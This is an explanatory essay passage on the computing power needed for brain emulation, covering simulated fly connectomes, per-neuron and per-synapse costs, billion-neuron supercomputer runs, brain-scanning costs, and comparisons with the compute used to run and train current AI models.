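In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment to find out how much this mattered. The rebuilt flies found fewer sources than the originals, but shuffling the wiring or disabling the mushroom body had much the same effect. Muñoz Arias then gave every network the same valence, +1. The table shows the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

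| Network | Original experiment | Rebuilt experiment | Rebuilt, with valence fixed at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| Random walk, no network | 2.2 | 1.9 | – |

The shuffled and damaged networks navigated about as well as the real one when the valence was fixed. A fly with the real wiring did no better than a random walk when the odour rule was switched off, so the wiring had affected navigation only by determining the valence.

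Minnick and colleagues had found something similar when they fixed the valence themselves, and they say their experiment doesn't show that the connectome calculates the turn. Their result is still informative, since a signal had to pass through four layers of neurons to produce a suitable valence. But a shuffled-wiring test can only show that the wiring affects whatever the network sends to the body. If the network sends only one number, the test provides little evidence about the rest of the brain's activity.

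Their learning experiment shows why it helps to use more than one control. They paired an odour with a simulated punishment signal that weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body. Before training, every fly reached the odour source, and afterwards none of the 20 did. Flies that received the punishment signal without the odour also avoided the odour, so the avoidance alone did not show that the flies had learned to associate the two. Each odour activated 68% of the mushroom body's main neurons, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly, and many of these neurons stayed active without any odour. After the researchers weakened one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, the flies learned to avoid the odour only when it came with the punishment signal.

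### What the wiring did without a walking controller

Muñoz Arias also had the motor neurons in the maps of the female and male nervous systems control the body's joints directly. Sugar on the mouthparts made both simulated flies extend the proboscis. When something pushed on a leg joint, the motor neurons resisted the push. This reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different simulated motors and artificial muscles.

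Muñoz Arias shuffled the wiring in different ways to test which of its features feeding depended on. The motor neuron MN9 stopped responding to sugar when he swapped connections across the whole nervous system, but still responded when he swapped them only between neurons of the same type. It fell silent or nearly so when he kept every connection and shuffled the synapse counts among each neuron's outputs. Feeding therefore seems to depend on which types of neuron connect and how strongly, but not on exactly which individual cells connect.

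Neither fly could stand or walk. The body sagged, and the fly tipped over when it tried to step with all six legs. In free flight, it tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. With added controllers for walking and flying, signals from the connectome could steer the fly, but its walking speed depended mainly on the simulated muscles or motors.

Both maps include the nerve cord, so adding the circuits missing from Eon's model wasn't enough to produce coordinated walking. The fly's wiring may still contain the necessary circuits, because the simulation shared most of the simplifications of Shiu's model and its body may move differently from a real fly's.

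Training is another way to make a connectome control a body. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used the fly's wiring as the layout of a trainable network and found that it learned more efficiently than networks with other layouts when trained to move a simulated fly. Networks can differ in how fast they learn even if they end up moving the fly equally well. But faster learning doesn't show that the trained network works like a fly's brain.

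### Fly connectomes playing video games

After Januszewski and Jain announced the male fly's complete map on 3 September 2026, programmers began connecting it to video games. Three days later, the software engineer Alex Wormuth announced a project to train a simulated fly brain to play the shooting game *Doom*. According to Gizmodo, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the program converts the network's activity into game controls. When the player's character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. Another developer, Jessica Paquette, used the map to play *Super Mario 64*.

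A third demonstration showed a fly playing *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Its creator said it had been trained too heavily on one song and couldn't play others. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the program therefore made little use of its visual input. He looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most lack a working loop from sensation to movement. Some train a flexible program to interpret the connectome's activity, much like the trained network in the digital sphinx. Others train the connectome's own connections.

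Flies don't play video games, so there is no natural behaviour to compare with. A programmer could still find out whether the wiring contributes anything by training a shuffled network in the same way and comparing the scores. Testing both networks on an unfamiliar level would show whether they had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves. Freezing the picture would show whether they were responding to the game.

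### Why a cheap walking fly is weak evidence about hardware

Ye's single chip can run a model of the male fly's nervous system in about real time. If someone connected the model to a simulated body with a good walking controller, the result could look much like a living fly. That resemblance would not show that a computer with the chip's speed and memory is enough for everything a fly can do.

The digital sphinx shows the flaw in that conclusion. Its worm network has about 1/460 as many neurons as a fly's brain, yet the simulated fly walked realistically. The same reasoning would imply that a few hundred model neurons and a trained controller can match a fly, when they reproduced one behaviour, walking, which the researchers had trained the system to imitate.

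A machine that only has to match a fly's abilities can legitimately use a separate controller. But an estimate of the hardware then has to include the computing power to run the controller, and an estimate of the total cost has to include training it. The machine would also have to do far more than walk across a simple arena, because a real fly can fly, escape from predators, court a mate and learn which smells to avoid.

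The controller substitutes for parts that a copy of a fly's brain should reproduce. Nobody knows how much computing power those parts would need. Some may need very little, since Minnick and colleagues repaired the escape pathway by adding one connection on each side. Coordinated walking and stable flight might also depend on a few missing measurements, or might require a more detailed model of every neuron.

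## Simulations at the scale of mouse and human brains

A model of the fly's brain could become much more detailed and still run on cheap hardware. But a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 600,000 times as many, so detail that takes almost no extra computing power in a fly model can make a human-sized model impossible to run. Researchers have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, but they used simple models of neurons and had to guess most of the wiring.

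### What each kind of detail costs

The table shows the arithmetic needed to simulate one neuron for a millisecond and the computing power needed to run 86 billion such neurons in real time. The figures do not include synapses.

| Neuron model | Operations per millisecond | Human brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Izhikevich, with long time steps | 10 to 40 | 9 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
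| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | A few hundred to over 1,000 | 2 × 10^16 to 10^17 or more |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | 3,450 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 100 compartments | About 69,000 | 6 × 10^18 |

The operation counts for the first three models come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The five-compartment figure comes from their data, as quoted in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the last row is that figure multiplied by 20. The AI model Claude helped write the post and did most of the detailed calculations.

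The amount of computation needed depends on how accurate the simulation has to be. With short time steps, the Izhikevich model can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond, and changing the step length can change how the model neuron behaves.

Compartments let a model include events that stay within one branch, such as a local burst of calcium. Zanichelli and colleagues say two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, but some models use thousands.

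Each synapse needs fewer operations than a neuron, but there are far more synapses. The Tsodyks–Markram model, one of the more realistic synapse models, includes short-term changes in synaptic strength by giving each synapse a limited supply of neurotransmitter. If every spike releases half of what is left, three spikes in quick succession release 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the original supply, which then recovers.

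Updating a Tsodyks–Markram synapse takes about eight operations, so 10,000 updates per second require 80,000 FLOP/s. If the human brain has 170 trillion synapses, each neuron has about 2,000 on average, and simulating them takes about 46 times as much computing power as simulating the five-compartment neuron itself.

Simulating lasting changes to synapses may add little arithmetic. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. Simulating this in a human brain would take about 10^16 FLOP/s by the LessWrong post's estimate, less than 0.2% of the arithmetic needed to update every synapse at every step. A model that also tracks the calcium in each synapse could double the arithmetic. Either way, the program has to store more data per synapse, 32 bytes instead of 16 by the post's estimate.

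Nobody has a comparable figure for neuromodulation. Simulating the slow chemical signals considered earlier would take about 10^15 FLOP/s, which would add little to the computing power needed for a model with detailed neurons.

Modelling individual molecules would take far more computing power. The post cites a 2025 simulation by Bartol and colleagues of about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took about 2,400 hours on one processor core. Running that one spine in real time would take about 860,000 cores, even if the work could be divided perfectly among them.

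### How complicated is one neuron?

The seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a cortical neuron needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, nearly 6,000 times as much as the five-compartment model. If every human neuron needed a network like this, none of the computers discussed here could run a whole brain in real time.

But imitating everything a neuron can do may be much harder than performing the neuron's function in the brain. The network had to predict the precise timing of spikes in response to many combinations of inputs. In a living brain, a neuron may receive a much narrower range of inputs, and the cells it signals to may respond mainly to the combined activity of many neurons. If 100 neurons all help to signal an edge, for example, a model could get the timing of many of their spikes wrong and still detect the edge.

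The LessWrong post points out that people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, which suggests that the brain tolerates some kinds of error. The evidence is indirect, because losing some neurons is different from simulating all of them with small errors. The argument is also weaker for a copy of a particular brain.

### The 2025 estimates for fly, mouse and human

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed for two kinds of brain model. The simpler model has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effects rise and fade. The more detailed one has five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and Tsodyks–Markram synapses.

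The next table applies the computing requirements above to three brains. It uses an assumed total of 10^11 synapses for the mouse, which is consistent with the researchers' published totals.

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 50 million | 100 billion | 170 trillion |
| FLOP/s for simple neurons | 6 × 10^8 to 6 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
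| FLOP/s for five-compartment neurons | 5 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^17 |
| FLOP/s for Tsodyks–Markram synapses | 4 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Memory for synapses | 0.8 gigabytes | 1.6 terabytes | 2.7 petabytes |

A gaming card could hold the more detailed fly model in memory, and the card's peak speed is nearly 20 times what the model needs. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that simulating a mouse brain needs 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. For a human brain, they estimate about 10 exaFLOP/s, or 10^19 FLOP/s, and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory.

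Synapses account for 98% of the arithmetic in the detailed human model, so using simpler neurons would barely reduce the total. This may be why Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the same totals for models with the simplest possible neurons. It equates them to about 20 graphics chips (GPUs) for a mouse and 20,000 for a human.

The estimate mentioned earlier, about 0.1 petaFLOP/s for a fairly simple mouse model, is 50 to 100 times lower than these newer totals. The difference could come from when the simulations update synapses. If a program updated them only when spikes arrived, the detailed mouse model in the table would need about 0.25 petaFLOP/s instead of 8, and a model with simpler neurons would need less.

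The 2025 estimates leave out neuromodulation, glia and long-term plasticity, so a model of either kind could not form lasting memories. If everything else were right, it might hold a conversation, but it couldn't remember it the next day.

### Runs with billions of neurons

Several groups have built simulations of roughly this size.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
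| Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | IBM Blue Gene/Q supercomputer |
| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | – | 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer |
| Fudan University's human-scale brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of China's LineShine |

A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives the details of the Compass and K computer runs. Compass ran 388 times slower than real time, and its neurons fired about eight times per second. The K computer run covered only the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that holds about 80% of the brain's neurons but has a very regular structure.

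*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022; journal version 2024), by Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the first of these runs to include all 86 billion neurons. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired seven times per second on average. Schons reports a larger, 120-fold slowdown, based on a run that took about ten hours to simulate five minutes.

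The Fugaku run, which Kuriyama and colleagues presented in November 2025, covers far fewer neurons in more detail. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025), its purpose is to let scientists perform "virtual experiments". The simulation has about 13% as many neurons as a whole mouse brain. The program reached an estimated 7.3 petaFLOP/s, which is within the 2025 estimate for an entire mouse brain. This does not show that Fugaku could run a whole mouse brain in real time, because the two figures are based on different neuron models and count different work.

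CerebroSim (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest run in the table by number of synapses. It ran on LineShine, an exascale computer (one that can do at least 10^18 operations per second). The simulation uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that never change. The researchers left out plasticity because they thought there was too little biological evidence to model it across the whole brain. They report how efficiently the program used the machine but not how much brain time it simulated, so readers can't compare its speed with a real brain's.

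### Where the wiring came from

None of these simulations used a measured connectome of a whole mammalian brain, because nobody has made one. Lu and colleagues based their model's wiring on an MRI scan of the brain of Jianfeng Feng, the mathematician who led the project. They gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few.

Feng and colleagues used a similar method for CerebroSim:

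1. They divided scans of the brain into voxels, 18,432 of them in the cortex and 1,536 elsewhere.
2. They gave each voxel a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's neuron cell bodies.
3. They used diffusion imaging, a type of MRI that follows the movement of water along bundles of axons, to estimate how likely neurons in each voxel were to connect to each of the others.
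4. They drew individual connections at random from those probabilities, and drew the strengths and delays of the synapses from bell curves.

Each voxel in the cortex contains about 870,000 neurons on average. The scan can suggest that many axons run from one voxel to another, but not which neurons send or receive them. The result is a random network with roughly human proportions. It lacks any of the scanned person's memories or skills that depend on which individual neurons connect.

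The checks on these models were also coarse. Lu's team converted their model's spikes into predicted functional MRI signals, which reflect blood oxygen, and found moderate correlations with Feng's own scans. Each measurement in these scans averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds. The CerebroSim team plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a healthy and an epileptic version of their model. The epileptic version fired less regularly, but the team doesn't report comparing either version with recordings of real neurons.

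These runs are therefore good evidence about how computers handle 86 billion simple neurons, but they are of very little use for estimating how much computing power it would take to reproduce what a human brain does.

### Why memory and communication are the bottleneck

CerebroSim reached 24.4 petaFLOP/s, only about 1% of the roughly 2,200 petaFLOP/s that the nodes it used can do. The main obstacles were storing the synapses, finding the right ones when a neuron fired, and sending spikes between nodes.

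The model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together hold about 2.7 petabytes, to fit in memory. Delivering a spike takes very little arithmetic, but its targets are scattered across that memory, so a processor often takes longer to fetch a synapse's data than to use it.

Feng and colleagues split the program into 294,912 processes, each responsible for some of the neurons. On average, a process had to send spikes to about 19,000 others. The messages averaged 357 bytes, but network links of this kind usually need messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. Sending such small messages separately would use about 4% of the links' capacity.

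The researchers reduced this waste by bundling messages heading in the same direction. They also used the time a real spike takes to travel along an axon. If a spike isn't due for another 50 steps, the program can send it whenever the network is free, while the processors continue calculating. These changes made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication software.

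Another technique saves memory by not storing synapses. CerebroSim's connections are random, so the program can recreate a neuron's synapses from a short "seed" number each time the neuron fires. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. Like the grouping of equal weights on Loihi 2, the technique works only if the connections never change. The connections must also follow a random rule, so a copy of a real brain couldn't use the technique for measured wiring.

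Better chips won't necessarily solve the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has grown about 3-fold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates would multiply arithmetic speed by about 240, memory bandwidth by 10 and link speed by 5.

Fast links are also expensive. Andregg (2023), in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, argued that a simple human-scale model might need less computing power than people assume, but that estimates often overlook communication. At his price of $10 per gigabit per second for networking equipment, the links for the nodes that ran CerebroSim would cost about $300 million.

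### Computing only when spikes arrive

As in the earlier estimates, a program can reduce computation by updating synapses only when spikes arrive, which is called event-driven simulation. The LessWrong post estimates that this takes about 100 FLOP per spike for a Tsodyks–Markram synapse. At one spike per second, event-driven simulation reduces the computation 800-fold, from 80,000 FLOP to 100.

The saving for the whole brain is smaller, because the program still has to update the five-compartment neurons at every step:

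Every synapse at every step: 3 × 10^17 + 1.4 × 10^19 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Synapses only when spikes arrive: 3 × 10^17 + 1.7 × 10^16 ≈ 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The total falls about 44-fold. Neurons now account for 95% of the arithmetic, up from 2%, so the total now depends mainly on how detailed the neuron models have to be. With leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, it would fall further, to about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

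The effect on memory is different. The table shows how many Nvidia H100 chips it would take to meet each requirement for running the five-compartment model in real time. It uses the post's figures for the chip: 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s for general arithmetic, 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second.

| Requirement | Chips needed, updating every synapse at every step | Chips needed, updating synapses when spikes arrive |
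|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | 4,700 |
| Memory capacity | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 9 million | 3,600 to 36,000 |

Updating everything at every step would require reading about 27 exabytes per second. That would take nine million chips, nearly a quarter of the 40 million H100-equivalents that will exist worldwide by the end of 2026, according to one forecast in the post. With event-driven updates, the program reads far less data, but from scattered places, which may reduce the chips' bandwidth to 10% to 30% of its peak. The higher number in the last cell assumes 10%.

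A synapse takes up memory whether or not it receives any spikes, so event-driven updating doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to store the model. Storing the extra information for long-term plasticity could double that number to about 68,000. The post's central estimate is 20,000 chips, costing about $40,000 per hour to rent, but it assumes that a detailed brain model would still work with less precise numbers and without many of its weakest synapses, which nobody has tested.

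The actual saving in computation is also uncertain. Tracking events itself takes computation, and the post's estimate of the overall speed-up after allowing for this is 10 to 50 times. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the advantage may shrink in large, densely connected networks that fire often. Most software for GPUs doesn't yet support event-driven models well.

Neuromorphic chips are designed to work this way. Intel's Hala Point system at Sandia National Laboratories can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, which is more neurons than a mouse has and about as many synapses as in the mouse estimate above. But real wiring can be hard to fit into many small memories even when their total capacity is large enough, as the fly model on Loihi 2 showed.

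### Could today's computers run a human-scale model?

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a human-scale model would need a large cluster, but that the hardware used for leading AI systems could run it. They compare it with xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100 chips at the time and a theoretical speed of over 100 exaFLOP/s. That speed is seven times what the five-compartment model needs, even without event-driven updates.

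The LessWrong post objects that the chips reach this speed only when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which is most of what AI models do. Brain simulations are too irregular to use the circuits built for this. For general arithmetic, the same 100,000 chips provide about 6.7 exaFLOP/s, roughly half of what the model needs. Memory bandwidth is a greater problem. If the program updated every synapse at every step, the cluster could read data only fast enough to run the model at most at about 1/90 of real-time speed.

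This objection seems right for a program that updates everything. But with event-driven updates, the five-compartment model would fit on about a third of the cluster, and the post itself concludes that tens of thousands of chips could run an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues also say their estimate assumes that the links between chips don't become the bottleneck, which may not hold in practice.

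Whether even modest biological realism is beyond today's supercomputers depends mostly on what "modest" means. The table compares the computing speed required by several models of a human brain with El Capitan's peak speed of 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

| Model | FLOP/s in real time | Multiple of El Capitan's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Five compartments, event-driven synapses | 3.2 × 10^17 | 0.2 |
| 100 compartments, event-driven synapses | 6 × 10^18 | 3.5 |
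| Five compartments, every synapse at every step | 1.4 × 10^19 | 8 |
| The 2008 roadmap's model of every compartment | 10^22 | 6,000 |

El Capitan also has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, about twice what the five-compartment model needs for its synapses. So the optimists are right if five compartments and fixed long-term wiring are enough, and if programmers can make event-driven updates work at this scale. If neurons need 100 compartments, the pessimists are right, though the machine could still run the model several times slower than real time if it had enough memory.

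Estimates based on peak speed overstate how fast all of these models would run. If El Capitan achieved only 1% of its peak, as LineShine did with CerebroSim, the five-compartment model would run about 20 times slower than real time. It might run faster than that, because updating detailed neurons is more regular work than delivering spikes.

A slow emulation could still be a faithful copy of a brain, and a researcher might be happy to wait for it, but it would be much less useful as a replacement for a person at work. Engineers can't speed it up indefinitely by adding chips. To run in real time, each step of the simulation has to finish in 100 microseconds. At 100 times real time, it would have to finish in one microsecond. A message takes about that long to make a single hop on LineShine's network, so there would be no time left for the calculation.

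### The cost of scanning a brain

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report of the same name, identifies the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

Scanning a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about half an exabyte of images. A human brain would produce 1 to 1.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). For comparison, one estimate puts the world's total digital storage in 2025 at around 16 zettabytes. Finishing the human scan in a year would require handling about 600 terabits per second. Existing compression methods can shrink the images 128-fold without making it harder to trace the neurons, which would cut the rate to about 5 terabits per second. Zanichelli and colleagues think that well-funded engineers could handle that rate.

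Imaging and tracing the cells are harder. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. With Google's newer PATHFINDER software, a person can proofread about 84 times as much tissue in an hour. If it worked equally well across a whole brain, proofreading might cost $80 million to $250 million.

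Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars once proofreading is mostly automatic. Multiplying by about 1,000 gives roughly $100 billion for the first human connectome at today's equipment prices. The LessWrong post estimates that scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take 190,000 machine-years and also cost around $100 billion. It suggests that expansion microscopy could reduce this to 16,000 machine-years and about $4 billion, but only if engineers combine the sharpness of one existing system with the speed of another. A human brain enlarged 24-fold in each direction would fill about 18 cubic metres and weigh 19 tonnes.

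Because a scan can't show activity and nobody can record every neuron in a mammal's brain, researchers would also have to infer much of the neurons' behaviour from their shape and chemistry. Some evidence suggests this could work. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Learning how synapses change over hours or days would take separate experiments on living neurons. The LessWrong post estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but leaves open how many would be enough.

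Schons suggests that a first convincing emulation, including all this work, would cost about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions of dollars for a human by the late 2040s. The human figure is lower than his estimate for a connectome alone at today's prices, so it assumes that costs will keep falling. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The forecast is for a generic human brain. Researchers would probably have to combine data from many people, and the result would not have any one person's memories or personality.

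## What working AI systems show about the hardware for human-level work

Nobody can emulate a human brain yet, but AI systems already match some of its abilities by other means, and engineers can estimate how much computing they use. If the goal is only to match what people can do, those estimates are more direct evidence of the computing needed than a map of any brain.

### What the best models can and can't do

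In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model that work on a task with little supervision) found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The agents may not deserve all the credit, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

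Models have also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one (results quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Chips don't change much in eight months, so the low scores in March were poor evidence that the hardware was too weak.

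Ordinary office work has proved harder. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades them as it would a person. The October round gave 11 tasks to six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the best two averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work.

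In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work and most social interaction, which a human brain also handles.

It is hard to tell whether the remaining failures come from too little hardware or from the wrong software. Settling for a first attempt looks more like a flaw in training than a lack of computing power, but larger models might also do it less often. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the hardware these models run on is enough for what they already do well.

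### The cost of running one copy

Take an illustrative language model with 10^11 active parameters (the ones it uses for a given token) that produces 100 tokens per second. At about two FLOP per active parameter per token, it needs:

2 FLOP × 10^11 parameters × 100 tokens per second = 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s

That is a fiftieth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith favours for the brain.

The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but the sizes can be roughly estimated from the compute used to train them. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. An older rule of thumb, from DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 120 × N² FLOP. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, which by this rule would correspond to about 9 × 10^11 active parameters.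 This is probably too high, because developers often train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run.

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second | Share of 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 10^11 | 2 × 10^13 | 2% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.75 × 10^11 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 3.5% |
| Inferred from a training run of 10^26 FLOP | 9 × 10^11 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 18% |
| Inferred from a training run of 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^12 | 5.8 × 10^14 | 58% |

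All four are below 10^15 and well within Carlsmith's wider range of 10^13 to 10^17. The figures exclude the computation for attention over earlier text, which can add a lot for long documents.

This agreement with the brain estimates could be a coincidence. Companies choose a model's size partly by what they can afford to run, so the computing power these models use is enough for their current abilities but may be more than those abilities require. A slower model might do just as well. The best comparison would be the total computation needed to finish a task. On a test of using ordinary computer programs, for example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

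Memory size and bandwidth matter for AI models, as they do for brain simulations. At one byte per parameter, the illustrative model takes up 100 gigabytes. Producing 100 tokens per second for a single user means reading 10^13 bytes per second, ten times what a high-end gaming card can deliver. Data centres run many conversations together, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. Emulations of different people couldn't share these reads, because each person's synapses are different.

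The arithmetic speed of chips is a poor guide to how much AI they can run. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of its AI chips grew only 2.6-fold.

### Many copies at once

The Navier–Stokes proof used 10,000 agents. If each ran at 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, together they used 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, as much as 200 brains at Carlsmith's figure, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP over 88 hours. With the larger model inferred from a 10^26 FLOP training run, the total would be nine times as much. Both totals assume that the agents produced tokens the whole time, but they may have spent part of it waiting for other programs to finish.

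Two hundred brains working for 88 hours is equivalent to one brain working continuously for about two years, or one person working full-time for about nine. Many mathematicians had spent longer than that on the problem. The comparison is rough, though, because they didn't have the agents' method, and the agents learned from mathematics that people had already written.

A human-equivalent machine is also worth more than one extra worker if its owner can copy it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon be running worldwide, an upper limit that assumes they use cheap models.

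### The cost of training

A child's brain has to learn before it can do an adult's work. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain activity of a person's first billion seconds, or about 32 years, would be equivalent to:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's wider range gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP for a human lifetime. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the central figure of about 10^24, and the model fell far short of an educated adult in most respects. With the methods of 2020, a human lifetime's worth of computation was not enough.

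Current models use more computation in training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that most of its models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the later stages of training. That is up to 100 lifetimes of brain computation at Carlsmith's central figure. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Few other recent figures are available, and Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies should publish them for every leading model.

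A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of its peak speed would do 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 FLOP in a month.

People learn from far less material than AI systems do. Carlsmith notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to match that. In a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Jacob Cannell estimates that GPT-3 saw nearly 1,000 times as much language as a person does. He thinks the brain can learn from less because it is effectively a much larger network. Experience is hard for an animal to get and synapses are fairly easy to add, while AI companies have plenty of text and limited memory.

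The brain also gets a head start from its inherited structure, which evolved through selection among an enormous number of animals. One way to measure that process is to add up the computation in every animal brain that ever lived. Published totals range from 10^41 to 10^45 FLOP, at least 10^17 times the figure for one lifetime.

That number probably overstates what the head start is worth. Most of the computation kept animals alive without improving the design of brains, and the results had to fit into a genome of less than a gigabyte. AI also has a head start, because engineers design its networks after many failed experiments and it learns from text that took billions of people to write. Neither 10^24 nor 10^41 is therefore a fair measure of what a machine needs, but the gap between them shows how much the answer depends on what counts as training.

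AI models also differ greatly from people in how much computation training takes compared with running. Byrnes notes that bringing up an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes as much computation as running one copy of a model for about 18,000 to 160,000 years, a range based on the illustrative model and the larger one inferred from that run. This is practical for a company because it trains the model once and can then make as many copies as it wants, whereas every engineer has to learn from the beginning.

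### The biological anchors forecast

In her 2020 report, known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used numbers like these to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She made several guesses at the computation required, including one based on a human lifetime and one based on all of evolution. For others, she started from Carlsmith's estimate for running a brain and worked out how much training a network of that size would need. Those guesses also depended on how long the AI would have to work at a task before anyone could judge the result, which might be seconds or years.

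Cotra gave each guess a weight and compared the result with a forecast of effective compute:

effective compute = money spent × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

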